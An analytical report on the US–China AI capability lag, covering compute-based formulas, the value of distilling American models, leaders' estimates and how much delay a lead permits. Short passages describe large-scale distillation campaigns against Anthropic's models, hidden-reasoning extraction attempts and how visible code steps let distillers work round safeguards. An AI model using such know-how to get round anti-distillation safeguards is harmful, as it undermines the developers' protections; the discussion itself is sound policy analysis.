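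If Chinese developers typically wait a month, the Mythos case implies an extra American lead of half a month to two and a half months. Two months is therefore possible, but Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous, so Anthropic may have held it back longer than most models. scaling01 suggests that more thorough American safety testing could add about one month, which seems a more cautious estimate for an ordinary model.

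The correction depends on how long the older American model that the Chinese one has matched was held back before release. Kimi K3 was far behind Mythos Preview, so the delay in releasing Mythos doesn't affect Kimi K3's current lag, but it does affect the catch-up lag. In July scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on the ECI and projected that it would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range of about nine to 14 months. Counting from February instead of the launch raises the central figure to more than a year. The same method put Kimi K3's current lag at only six months.

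### From computing power to months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated the American lead from its causes instead of from test scores. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces it by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found by comparing released models.

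The conversion from computing power to months depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, effective compute doubles.

Suppose effective compute grows *g*-fold a year in both countries and American developers always have *R* times as much. Chinese developers reach today's American level once growth has multiplied their own effective compute by *R*, which takes

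lag in months = 12 × ln *R* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months if *g* is 16^(12/13), or about 13. The IFP estimate thus implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year.

The result depends on the growth rate and the size of the advantage. A second IFP publication, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, puts the advantage at about tenfold and says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. The leads in the table are calculated from the formula, and the fivefold growth in training compute is an assumption.

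| Growth in training compute | Improvement in algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Lead from a 16-fold advantage | Lead from a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not separated | Not separated | 13-fold a year | 13.0 months | 10.8 months |
| 5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 15-fold a year | 12.3 months | 10.2 months |
| 5-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 30-fold a year | 9.8 months | 8.1 months |
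| 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year | 8.5 months | 7.1 months |

A lead of thirteen months is at the long end of the estimates. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the lead because it lets the trailing developer reach a given level of capability sooner with the same chips.

Estimates of the advantage in computing power also vary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates a fivefold American advantage but expects a lead of only three to six months, noting that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. At the growth rates in the table, a fivefold advantage equals a lead of five to seven and a half months. National totals can mislead because the capability of the best models depends on how much computing power the best-equipped developers can put into them.

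The formula also assumes that better algorithms reach both countries at the same time. If Chinese developers were limited to methods as old as their lag, only growth in their computing power would help them catch up. At fivefold growth, a 16-fold advantage would then be worth almost 21 months. The 13-month estimate therefore assumes that Chinese developers learn of new methods quickly or invent equally good ones, so it does not show how far behind an isolated China would be.

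### What distillation is worth

Halving a 13-month lead is equivalent to a fourfold saving in computing power, because it shrinks a 16-fold disadvantage to a fourfold one. We can compare that saving with results from distillation experiments.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho reviews evidence on how much distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, helps developers with less computing power. When DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series on the outputs of R1, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 79.8% for R1. On one science benchmark, distillation improved results as much as using several times more computing power in pre-training, a model's basic training. On one mathematics benchmark, it was equivalent to using more than a hundred times more. Ho distrusts results that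 vary so much between benchmarks. Based on broader sets of tests, he guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

A fourfold saving fits that guess, though Ho calls the evidence patchy. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. IFP gives a figure of about seven months in its second publication but attributes it to the American industry, which has an interest in a high number.

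The saving comes from the way developers now train models. American companies spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that work. A developer that trains on another model's finished answers can skip much of this trial and error.

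*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on answers copied from another model mostly gives a developer a starting point, and that the major gains in capability come from the reinforcement learning afterwards. Its author, who works at the AI company Zyphra, adds that Chinese experts could write comparable training data, but more slowly and at greater cost. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines how three Chinese developers used Anthropic's models and calls the impact "very mixed".

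If the sceptics are right and distillation gives only a twofold saving, Chinese developers would still have an eightfold disadvantage. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that implies a lag of 9.7 months, which is longer than most measured lags. If it grows 30-fold, the implied lag is 7.3 months, which is close to the measured lags. The measured lag therefore can't show whether distillation helps a lot or a little, because nobody knows the growth rate precisely enough. IFP's prediction of a 6.5-month lag is plausible, but its agreement with Epoch AI's average is weak evidence for the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation.

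The benefit of distillation also depends on computing power. The smallest Qwen model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on the same mathematics test. A developer that lacks the computing power to train a large model gains less from distilling a strong one, so losing chips would also make distillation less useful.

### What else developers gain by following

ChinaTalk suspects that following American companies is worth more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only one of the benefits. According to the article, Chinese developers can also read about promising methods, adopt techniques that American companies have already proven and perhaps steal secrets. Waiting can save them money too. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, and the sellers often offer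 them to others months later at much lower prices.

Once a result is proven, competitors also know where to put their effort. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 with R1 is another case. Ho's colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 calculations to train R1, and they speculate that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

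This kind of copying narrows the lag less than such cases suggest. American developers can copy Chinese methods too, especially when DeepSeek and others publish them. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so following American developers hasn't spared them the work of finding out what succeeds. Even a developer that understood a new American model on the day of its release would need time to train its own, three months in Ho's example.

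Some Chinese developers also see a limit to following. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader. Distillation also helps little once a developer has nearly caught up, because there is little left to copy.

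### Do scarce chips make developers more efficient?

One objection to all these calculations is that they assume Chinese and American developers use chips equally well. DeepSeek built its reputation on methods that save memory and computing power, and a company with few chips has more reason to look for such methods. It can also take more risks, because it loses much less when an unusual idea fails in a small training run than an American developer would in a run many times larger.

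Ho accepts the incentive but doubts that it gives Chinese developers an overall advantage. Finding a better algorithm takes experiments, which use most of the computing power at AI companies, and some methods show benefits only at large scale. Richer companies can therefore test more ideas. They can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of computing power, developed Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that relate computing power to performance, and reasoning models.

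The objection implies a shorter lag than predicted only if Chinese developers found efficient methods faster than American ones and kept the benefit to themselves. The second condition is hard to meet because Chinese developers tend to publish their methods. But Ho admits that his evidence is limited and that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn his conclusion.

The Business Times reports that in November 2026 Z.ai said a new design lets GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, it will show that a developer short of chips can make up some of the difference through design. The lag would shrink only if American developers didn't soon do the same.

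### Delays by early December 2026

The clearest observed delay is at Z.ai. The company planned to release its flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, two anonymous sources told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times. One of them attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that month, so the delay doesn't mean its progress stopped.

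Moonshot AI's last three major models came out six months apart. At that pace K4 would be due in January 2027, so the company was not yet behind its usual schedule. An anonymous source says that the safeguards have slowed the company's work and that it has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. That would reduce the safeguards' effect on the lag, at least until Google and Meta improve their own defences.

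Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its safeguards reduced its testers' success in extracting hidden reasoning from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk reported both figures, which measure access to data, not the capability of Chinese models.

A 95% cut in the data available for distillation may reduce the benefit by less than 95%. Ho notes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 95% cut would still leave 5 billion. Matching the newest models probably takes more tokens than distilling R1, so this doesn't show that the safeguards have failed.

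Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the finished code and most of the steps, such as editing a file or running a test, remain visible. Chinese companies can train on those steps and check the code automatically. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures.

New American limits on rented chips can explain little of the delay so far, because Z.ai's November date was too early for them to have had much effect. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for data centres outside the United States that rent Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that already offered such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*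 (2026).

The rule could matter much more in 2027. IFP notes that the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Companies have already begun to react. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries.

### Forecasts of a longer lag

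The larger delays are still predictions. The Reuters source at Z.ai says the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A source at Moonshot says that if the company loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, which would put K4 around the middle of 2027. That is a worst case, since the Commerce Department will decide on licences case by case.

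A longer interval between releases raises the average lag even if each model comes out equally far behind, because the lag keeps growing until the next release. Stretching the interval from six months to 12 raises the average lag by three months and the lag just before a release by six. These figures apply to a single developer, whereas China's lag depends on whichever Chinese developer has the best model, and the rule will not affect all of them equally.

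Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips, which are a weak replacement for Nvidia's for now. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, it would take 25 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips to match the peak speed of one Nvidia Rubin R200 when running models. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

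Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term. He thinks safeguards against distillation will first affect the smaller updates between flagship models, because these depend most on refining an existing model. He expects limits on computing power to hurt the flagships more, because their initial training needs so much of it.

Tom's Hardware bases its nine-month projection on an estimate by Mozilla, which put open-weight models three to six months behind in September. The article shows no calculation for the increase. Under the formula, with 13-fold growth in effective compute, either halving the saving from distillation or doubling the American advantage in computing power would add 3.2 months to the lag. That would raise a lag of 6.5 months to almost ten.

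Nine months is therefore a reasonable guess for the lag after a serious but partial loss of chips or data. But the measured lag could also reach nine months simply because time passes between Chinese releases. Kimi K3's lag on the ECI was 5.9 months on 1 September and would have passed nine in early December if no Chinese developer had released a stronger model. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind at release, so a new Chinese flagship that was clearly further behind on its own release day would be better evidence of a growing lag.

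## Statements by company leaders and officials

Company leaders and officials have estimated that Chinese models trail American ones by anything from "nanoseconds" to a year. Most estimates given in months are fairly close to the lags measured at the time, but claims that the gap has vanished are not. Some of the most pessimistic assessments of Chinese models come from their own developers.

| Speaker | Date | Words | What the speaker compared | Speaker's interest |
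|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | June 2025 | "Maybe they're 3-6 months" | Models, not chips | Wants light regulation; invests in AI |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | November 2025 | "nanoseconds behind America" | The "AI race", including energy | Sells AI chips, which export controls limit |
| Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai | January 2026 | "our gap might still be widening" | Chinese and American models | Z.ai had just listed its shares |
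| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2026 | "a matter of months" | Chinese and Western models | Competes with Chinese developers |
| Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral | January 2026 | "fairy tale" | The idea that China lags | Sells open-weight models against closed American ones |
| Donald Trump | January 2026 | "leading China by a lot" | AI in general | Defends his own record |
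| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | April 2026 | "within 12 months" | A Chinese equivalent of Mythos | Wants a protected lead and a slower frontier |
| David Sacks | June 2026 | "only six to nine months ahead" | The two countries | Opposes licensing of models |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | June 2026 | "Probably Q1" | A Chinese match for Claude Fable 5 | Runs a rival American developer |
| Tang Jie | June 2026 | "won't take that long" | The same | Z.ai's market value had risen twelvefold |
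| Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | Late July 2026 | "around 6–8 months behind" | Chinese and American AI | Wants tighter chip controls |
| Ro Khanna, Democratic congressman | August 2026 | "potentially only 3-6 months behind" | Technical capabilities | Wants CAISI to publish more about Chinese models |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | September 2026 | "can't be in the lead" | Chinese open-weight models | Opposes heavier regulation |

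### Where Sacks got his figure

Sacks was already putting the gap at three to six months in early 2025. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he said that DeepSeek-R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. His figure was therefore the time DeepSeek took to match one OpenAI model, counted from the release of o1-preview.

At an Amazon Web Services event in June 2025, Sacks repeated his estimate that China was three to six months behind and warned about excessive regulation, as Alper (2025) reported for Reuters in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House then clarified that he meant only models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, Sacks put Nvidia about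 two years ahead of Huawei. Quoting three to six months as the gap "in AI" therefore leaves out chips, where he thought America's lead was safest.

By June 2026 his estimate of the American lead had grown by three months, but his conclusion hadn't changed. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said that "every month counts" and that an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the one for drugs, could make the US lose the race.

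Five weeks later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Sacks wrote that it was "scoring at or near the frontier". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he pointed to its first place on an Arena leaderboard for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. That leaderboard measures one skill, and on the ECI the model still trailed by several months.

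### Which numbers fit the measurements

The measured lags in this table come from applying Epoch AI's written counting rule to its September 2026 scores, then adding a month for each month since the best Chinese model's release.

| Speaker and date | Stated lag | Measured lag at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | At most 5.7 months |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months, then 5.7 after Kimi K2.5 |
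| Sacks, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Just under 6 months |
| Dean Ball of OpenAI, July 2026 | About 3.5 to 6.5 months | 4.4 months |
| McGuire, late July 2026 | 6 to 8 months | About 5 months |
| Khanna, August 2026 | 3 to 6 months | 5.3 months |

Ball said that in coding sessions Kimi K3 matched "the best public models from Q1 2026", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. He didn't give a figure in months, so the range in the table is the time between that quarter and the model's release in mid-July.

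Sacks's figure for June 2026 looks slightly too long by the ECI, but CAISI's latest published estimate at the time was about eight months. McGuire's figure looks too long for the weeks after Kimi K3 came out. But in his interview with Froman, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he was describing the gap China maintains over time, and the average gap for 2026 was six to seven months. He also attributes a figure of about six months to the joint British and American cyber assessment of Kimi K3, although the assessment gave scores rather than a lag.

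Khanna (2026) used the range in a letter complaining that CAISI no longer publishes results on how Chinese models manipulate content. Sacks had given the same range 14 months earlier, and DeepSeek also gave it for V4.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranges are wide, and anyone who said "three to nine months" would have been right on most days since early 2025. The speakers had also probably seen published estimates, so they may have been repeating those estimates instead of independently confirming them.

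*On Kimi K3*, a more independent assessment by the commentator thezvi, puts the model at least four months behind American ones, with a median guess of six. He thinks the gap is smaller in post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning, and larger in pre-training. He says the lag is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", because American models improve more in each one.

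None of these figures appears to be based on a survey of experts. PolitiFact asked a few experts, chosen by a reporter, about Trump's claim to be leading "by a lot". They put China just months behind, which could mean two months or eleven. Trump's phrase is too vague to check, since six months may be a lot to someone who expects AI to change everything in two years. A useful survey would have to specify the skill, the date and the point from which the lag is counted.

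### Claims that the gap has gone

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", citing its cheap energy as well as Western cynicism and export restrictions. He then said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds" behind. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Huang may have a vested interest. Taken literally, the "nanoseconds" claim is wrong, as DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.7 months behind when it came out a few weeks later. But Huang was talking largely about power supply and regulation, which a lag between models doesn't measure.

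Mensch's claim is easier to test because he denied that there was a lag, calling it a "fairy tale." In January 2026 the best Chinese model trailed by nearly seven points on the ECI. His claim would have been closer to the truth a year earlier, when R1 trailed by three points.

McGuire reports that Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable. Kimi K3 scores 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI. Moonshot had a reason to describe its model favorably, since it reportedly told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

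The press went further than most officials. The day after Kimi K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's "commanding lead" was gone. Its main evidence was user votes on Arena, where Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at front-end code and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text. These results are real, but user votes have weaknesses as a measure of general capability.

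### Forecasts with a date

Amodei's claim is a forecast, so it can't be compared with the lag in the same quarter. Its exact wording is also uncertain because the source is poor. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (gentic.news, 2026) is labeled "AI-Generated" and, 11 days after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, called Mythos an internal project that the company had not described in detail.

If the quotation is right, Amodei expects China to reproduce Mythos's capabilities by April 2027 at the latest. People who cite this as a 12-month lag misread it, because the date is an upper limit. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks nearly as often as Mythos, which suggests that one part of the forecast nearly came true after only four months. For general capability, scaling01 extrapolates the Chinese trend to reach Mythos's level in March 2027, just inside the limit.

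Musk and Tang disagreed about how soon China would have a rival to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that it would probably happen in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long. Shen reports in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?* that Tang expected a match before the end of 2026. Musk's estimate implies a lag of seven to ten months, and Tang's implies less than seven.

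Musk's prediction fits the trend better, because Fable 5 and Mythos Preview have almost the same estimated score. Tang could still have been right in early December, but Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late and might not appear until 2027. Neither man named a test, so both could claim to be right. Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 in the front-end coding votes within six weeks.

### The pessimists in Beijing

In January 2026 several of China's leading developers met at a summit that Z.ai organised with Tsinghua University. Z.ai had just gone public, which gave the company's Tang a reason to promote its models, but he told the audience that Chinese developers released open models partly "to make ourselves feel good" and that the gap with American models hadn't narrowed as they imagined, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

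The reports differ on his reason. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says American models are mostly closed. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes him as saying the United States has many models it has not released. The second is the better argument, because outsiders can pay to test a closed model but not an unreleased one.

The lag on the ECI had grown throughout 2025, so public scores supported Tang even without the hidden models. The lag then stopped growing, so he was less accurate about what came next.

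Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, was asked for the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. He said "Below 20 percent" and called even that "very optimistic", according to Liu in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Business Today (2026) adds that people at Tencent and Z.ai reportedly held similar views. A low chance of overtaking doesn't imply any particular lag, since a Chinese company could stay just behind the leaders for the whole period.

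Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, was less frank. He spoke at the summit mostly about technical methods and claimed that the company's K2 model had surpassed OpenAI on some core benchmarks. DeepSeek didn't attend.

Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer who now teaches at Peking University, also thinks the gap may be widening. According to Index.vn, he argues that Chinese models with strong benchmark scores don't necessarily do as well in real use. He no longer works for a developer, but he gives no figure that anyone could check.

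These admissions deserve some weight because they could have hurt the speakers' companies, but a Chinese developer that blames a chip shortage is also arguing for more chips and money. By June, Tang had changed his tone and was promising investors and rivals that China would soon match the best American model. Z.ai's market value had risen from $6.8 billion at its January listing to $83.9 billion, according to *6/16* (mtslive, 2026).

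### Catching up and going first

Hassabis thinks Chinese developers can catch up to the frontier but doubts that they can push beyond it, a distinction that a lag measured in months does not capture. He points out that they have produced nothing comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers invented the transformer, so this comparison favors his own company. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he blames "mindset" more than a lack of chips.

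Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, said in Beijing that once somebody has proved that a method works, as with pre-training, he expects Chinese teams to master it "within a few months or some period of time". Nobody has proved a method for problems such as continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its training ends, and he said that people in China still prefer safer work.

Lutnick told Axios (*Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, 2026) that Chinese models are students of American ones, and that a student can't lead while learning from the teacher. The July assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI gave his department good evidence of an American lead, at least in cyber skill. But his argument holds only if Chinese developers do nothing except learn from American models. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, found Kimi K3's results "impossible to explain through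 distillation alone". thezvi is sure that Moonshot distilled Claude, but also says distillation is nothing close to the whole story.

A measured lag shows how quickly Chinese developers repeat what American ones have done, but not how quickly they would advance with nobody ahead of them. The opinions of Hassabis, Yao and Lin are probably better evidence of that than any benchmark.

### What insiders know

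Unlike outside testers, company leaders can see finished but unreleased models, early results from training runs and how their companies divide their computing power. Lin's remarks on computing power are the most informative. He estimated that America has ten to 100 times as much as China overall, and said that serving customers takes the vast majority of his team's computing power, while OpenAI and others put a huge share of theirs into research on the next generation of models.

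The share of computing power a company devotes to research matters as much as its total. If an American company has 16 times the computing power of a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese company can spare only a tenth, the American company has 80 times as much for research. That difference won't show up in benchmark scores until the research has produced new models, so Lin's pessimism could be justified even while the measured lag stays short.

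But each leader has inside knowledge only of his own company. Amodei knows what Anthropic has not yet released but must judge Chinese developers mainly by what they publish, so he may overstate the lag. In June, Tang knew how Z.ai's next models were coming along but not what Anthropic or OpenAI would release in the meantime, so he may have been too hopeful. His January remark about unreleased American models was an inference, though a plausible one.

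### Who gains from which number

In July 2026, with Nvidia's shares falling after Kimi K3's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese models "excellent" but said there was "zero possibility" of China running American companies off the road (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). His commercial reasoning was that "free AI should be great for chips." Huang has argued both that the lag is tiny and that China can't win, and either belief benefits a chip seller. A tiny lag suggests that export controls have failed, and if China can't win, selling to it seems harmless.

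The argument for lighter rules is strongest if the American lead is a few months, because a lead that size is worth defending and easy to lose. But Sacks opposed strict regulation both when he put the lead at three to six months and when he put it at six to nine. Lutnick thinks the lead is secure, and when Axios asked whether the government would regulate AI more heavily, he answered, "No, the opposite." All three views of the lead went with the same policy, so the size of the lead can't have decided the policy.

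The case for more chip controls is strongest if the lag is moderate. With no lag, the existing controls would look useless, and with a lag of several years, more controls would look unnecessary. McGuire's estimate of six to eight months therefore suits his case well, particularly as he adds that China depends increasingly on American technology to stay that close. His stake in the argument is a reason to check the estimate rather than reject it, and the estimate is roughly right.

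## How much delay a given lead allows

Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. On current estimates of that dependence, American developers with a seven-month lead could lose between seven and 14 months of progress before China draws level. By comparison, the pauses that American companies took in 2026 lasted weeks.

### The arithmetic of a slowdown

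A rough calculation needs three quantities. The lead is *G* months. American developers slow to a fraction *u* of their normal speed, so *u* = 0 is a full stop and *u* = 0.5 is half speed. The share of Chinese progress that doesn't depend on American progress is *a*, and the rest rises and falls with American speed.

In each month of the slowdown, American developers make *u* months of normal progress, while Chinese developers make *a* + (1 − *a*)*u*. The difference is *a*(1 − *u*), which is how much the gap closes every month. The two countries therefore draw level after

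*T* = *G* / [*a*(1 − *u*)] months

The table applies the formula to the shortest, average and longest lags that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Lead | Full stop, *a* = 1 | Full stop, *a* = 0.5 | Half speed, *a* = 1 | Half speed, *a* = 0.5 | Three-quarter speed, *a* = 1 | Three-quarter speed, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
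| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 14 | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| 14 months | 14 | 28 | 28 | 56 | 56 | 112 |

The total delay American developers can accept before parity is *G*/*a*, whether they stop or only slow down. With *G* = 7 and *a* = 0.5, a full stop uses up their lead in 14 months. At half speed the lead lasts 28 months, during which they make 14 months of progress, so they also end up 14 months behind where they would have been. This makes *G*/*a* a better measure of the safety margin than *G* alone.

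Dependence changes the argument that the lead limits restraint. The simple version is that China takes the lead if a restraint sets American developers back by more months (*n*) than China trails (*m*). Once we allow for dependence, *n* has to be larger than *m*/*a*. Suppose the lead is eight months and Amodei gets the shorter of the "extra year or two" he wants for safety work. That one-year delay would give China the lead if *a* = 1, but not if *a* is below two-thirds.

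Halving *a* has the same effect as doubling *G*. A four-month lead over a rival with *a* = 0.5 allows eight months of delay, while a seven-month lead over a fully independent rival allows only seven. Evaluators have done a great deal of work to determine whether the lead is four months or seven, but much less to estimate *a*, which can affect the allowable delay just as much.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

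tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, espionage, smuggled chips and training environments bought from American suppliers.

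The homegrown share differs slightly from *a*. Smuggled Nvidia chips are American, but they would keep running if American AI research stopped, so their contribution counts toward *a*. Gains from distilling each new American model don't count, because they depend on new American models.

Nobody has measured *a* directly, but several estimates imply that it is about a half:

- ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind and thinks it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow, partly on the basis of IFP's calculation from computing power. If American developers stopped and following lost its value at once, China would need those 13 to 14 months to reach the level where they had stopped.
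- AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw lead at about four to eight months and expects China to take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies an *a* between one-third and two-thirds.
- Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast. A Chinese developer working alone would then move at 53% of American speed. The lag has stayed fairly steady, so following would have to supply the other 47%.

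ChinaTalk's and Parrack's estimates both rely heavily on the American advantage in computing power, so they are not independent. If Chinese developers use their chips better than these two estimates assume, *a* is higher in both. AI Futures Project instead points to China's distillation of American models and its use of algorithms discovered in the United States.

Scores from the autumn of 2025 provide a rough test. For more than three months after GPT-5 came out, the best American score on the ECI stayed within a point of GPT-5's. A fully independent China should have closed much of the gap in that time. Instead, the best Chinese score rose from 144.8 in late July to 146.5 at the start of December, or about five points a year, when the American trend was 14. This fits a low *a*, but the scores are uncertain by several points, and American developers were still working even though they hadn't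 released anything much better.

According to Hindustan Times, some experts put the dependence higher still, comparing China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Taken literally, this means *a* = 0, so America would keep its lead however much it slowed down. That is too strong, because Chinese developers have chips and researchers of their own. The same article says that much of China's progress is homegrown. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also calls the Chinese companies inventive, but argues that they couldn't keep up without American help.

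Moonshot AI denies that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. According to The Business Times, the company told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, at least one leading Chinese developer depends less on distillation than the estimates suggest.

Dependence probably also varies by skill. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have relied on American models most for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillation campaigns, and about 13 million of them came from a MiniMax campaign focused on agentic coding. A later Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges targeted software engineering and long tasks. An American slowdown might therefore hold China back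 most in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

Chinese developers also depend on American ones for direction. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. This dependence wouldn't slow China much at the start of an American pause, because its developers already know what the best American models can do. It would matter more after China caught up, when its developers would have to choose the next step themselves.

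### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *a* as constant, but Chinese developers could keep learning from American models that were already public. Suppose they kept their normal speed for the first four months of a full American stop and then fell to half speed. They would close a seven-month gap in ten months, rather than the 14 it would take at half speed from the start. Near the end they might slow down further, since there would be little left to copy.

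It also assumes that the United States would use up its whole lead, which no government would plan to do. If the United States kept three months in reserve, a seven-month lead would allow eight months of delay with *a* = 0.5 and four with *a* = 1. A four-month lead would allow only two months and one month, respectively.

Some of the lead has to be kept in reserve because measurements of it are late and uncertain. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six between May and July 2026, and major Chinese releases come months apart. AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That plan is reasonable if officials notice in time and companies can restart quickly, but a Chinese developer might hold back its best model and give no warning.

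Theft could erase the American lead however fast American companies move. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights (its trained parameters) or the methods behind it, and says that American developers are not on track to protect themselves against a state. He and AI Futures Project see this as a reason to slow down. If a company races to build a superhuman model with poor security, China may get the model too. Slowing down would give the company time to improve its security first.

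The biggest complication is that AI may speed up AI research. If American developers were moving at five times today's speed, a seven-month lag would equal 35 months of progress at today's rate. In one AI Futures Project example, AI takes a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly every mental task. Seven months is more than a third of that period, so a country that far behind could face a rival with a very different kind of system.

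Faster research would also invalidate the formula's assumption that the independent part of Chinese progress keeps pace with unrestrained American progress. IFP points out that a paced version of automated research might still improve models much faster than research does today. Suppose automation would let American developers work at four times today's speed, but a rule limits them to twice today's speed. If China continued at today's speed, the American lead would grow despite the rule. If China automated its research equally well, it would work at four times today's speed and the lead would shrink.

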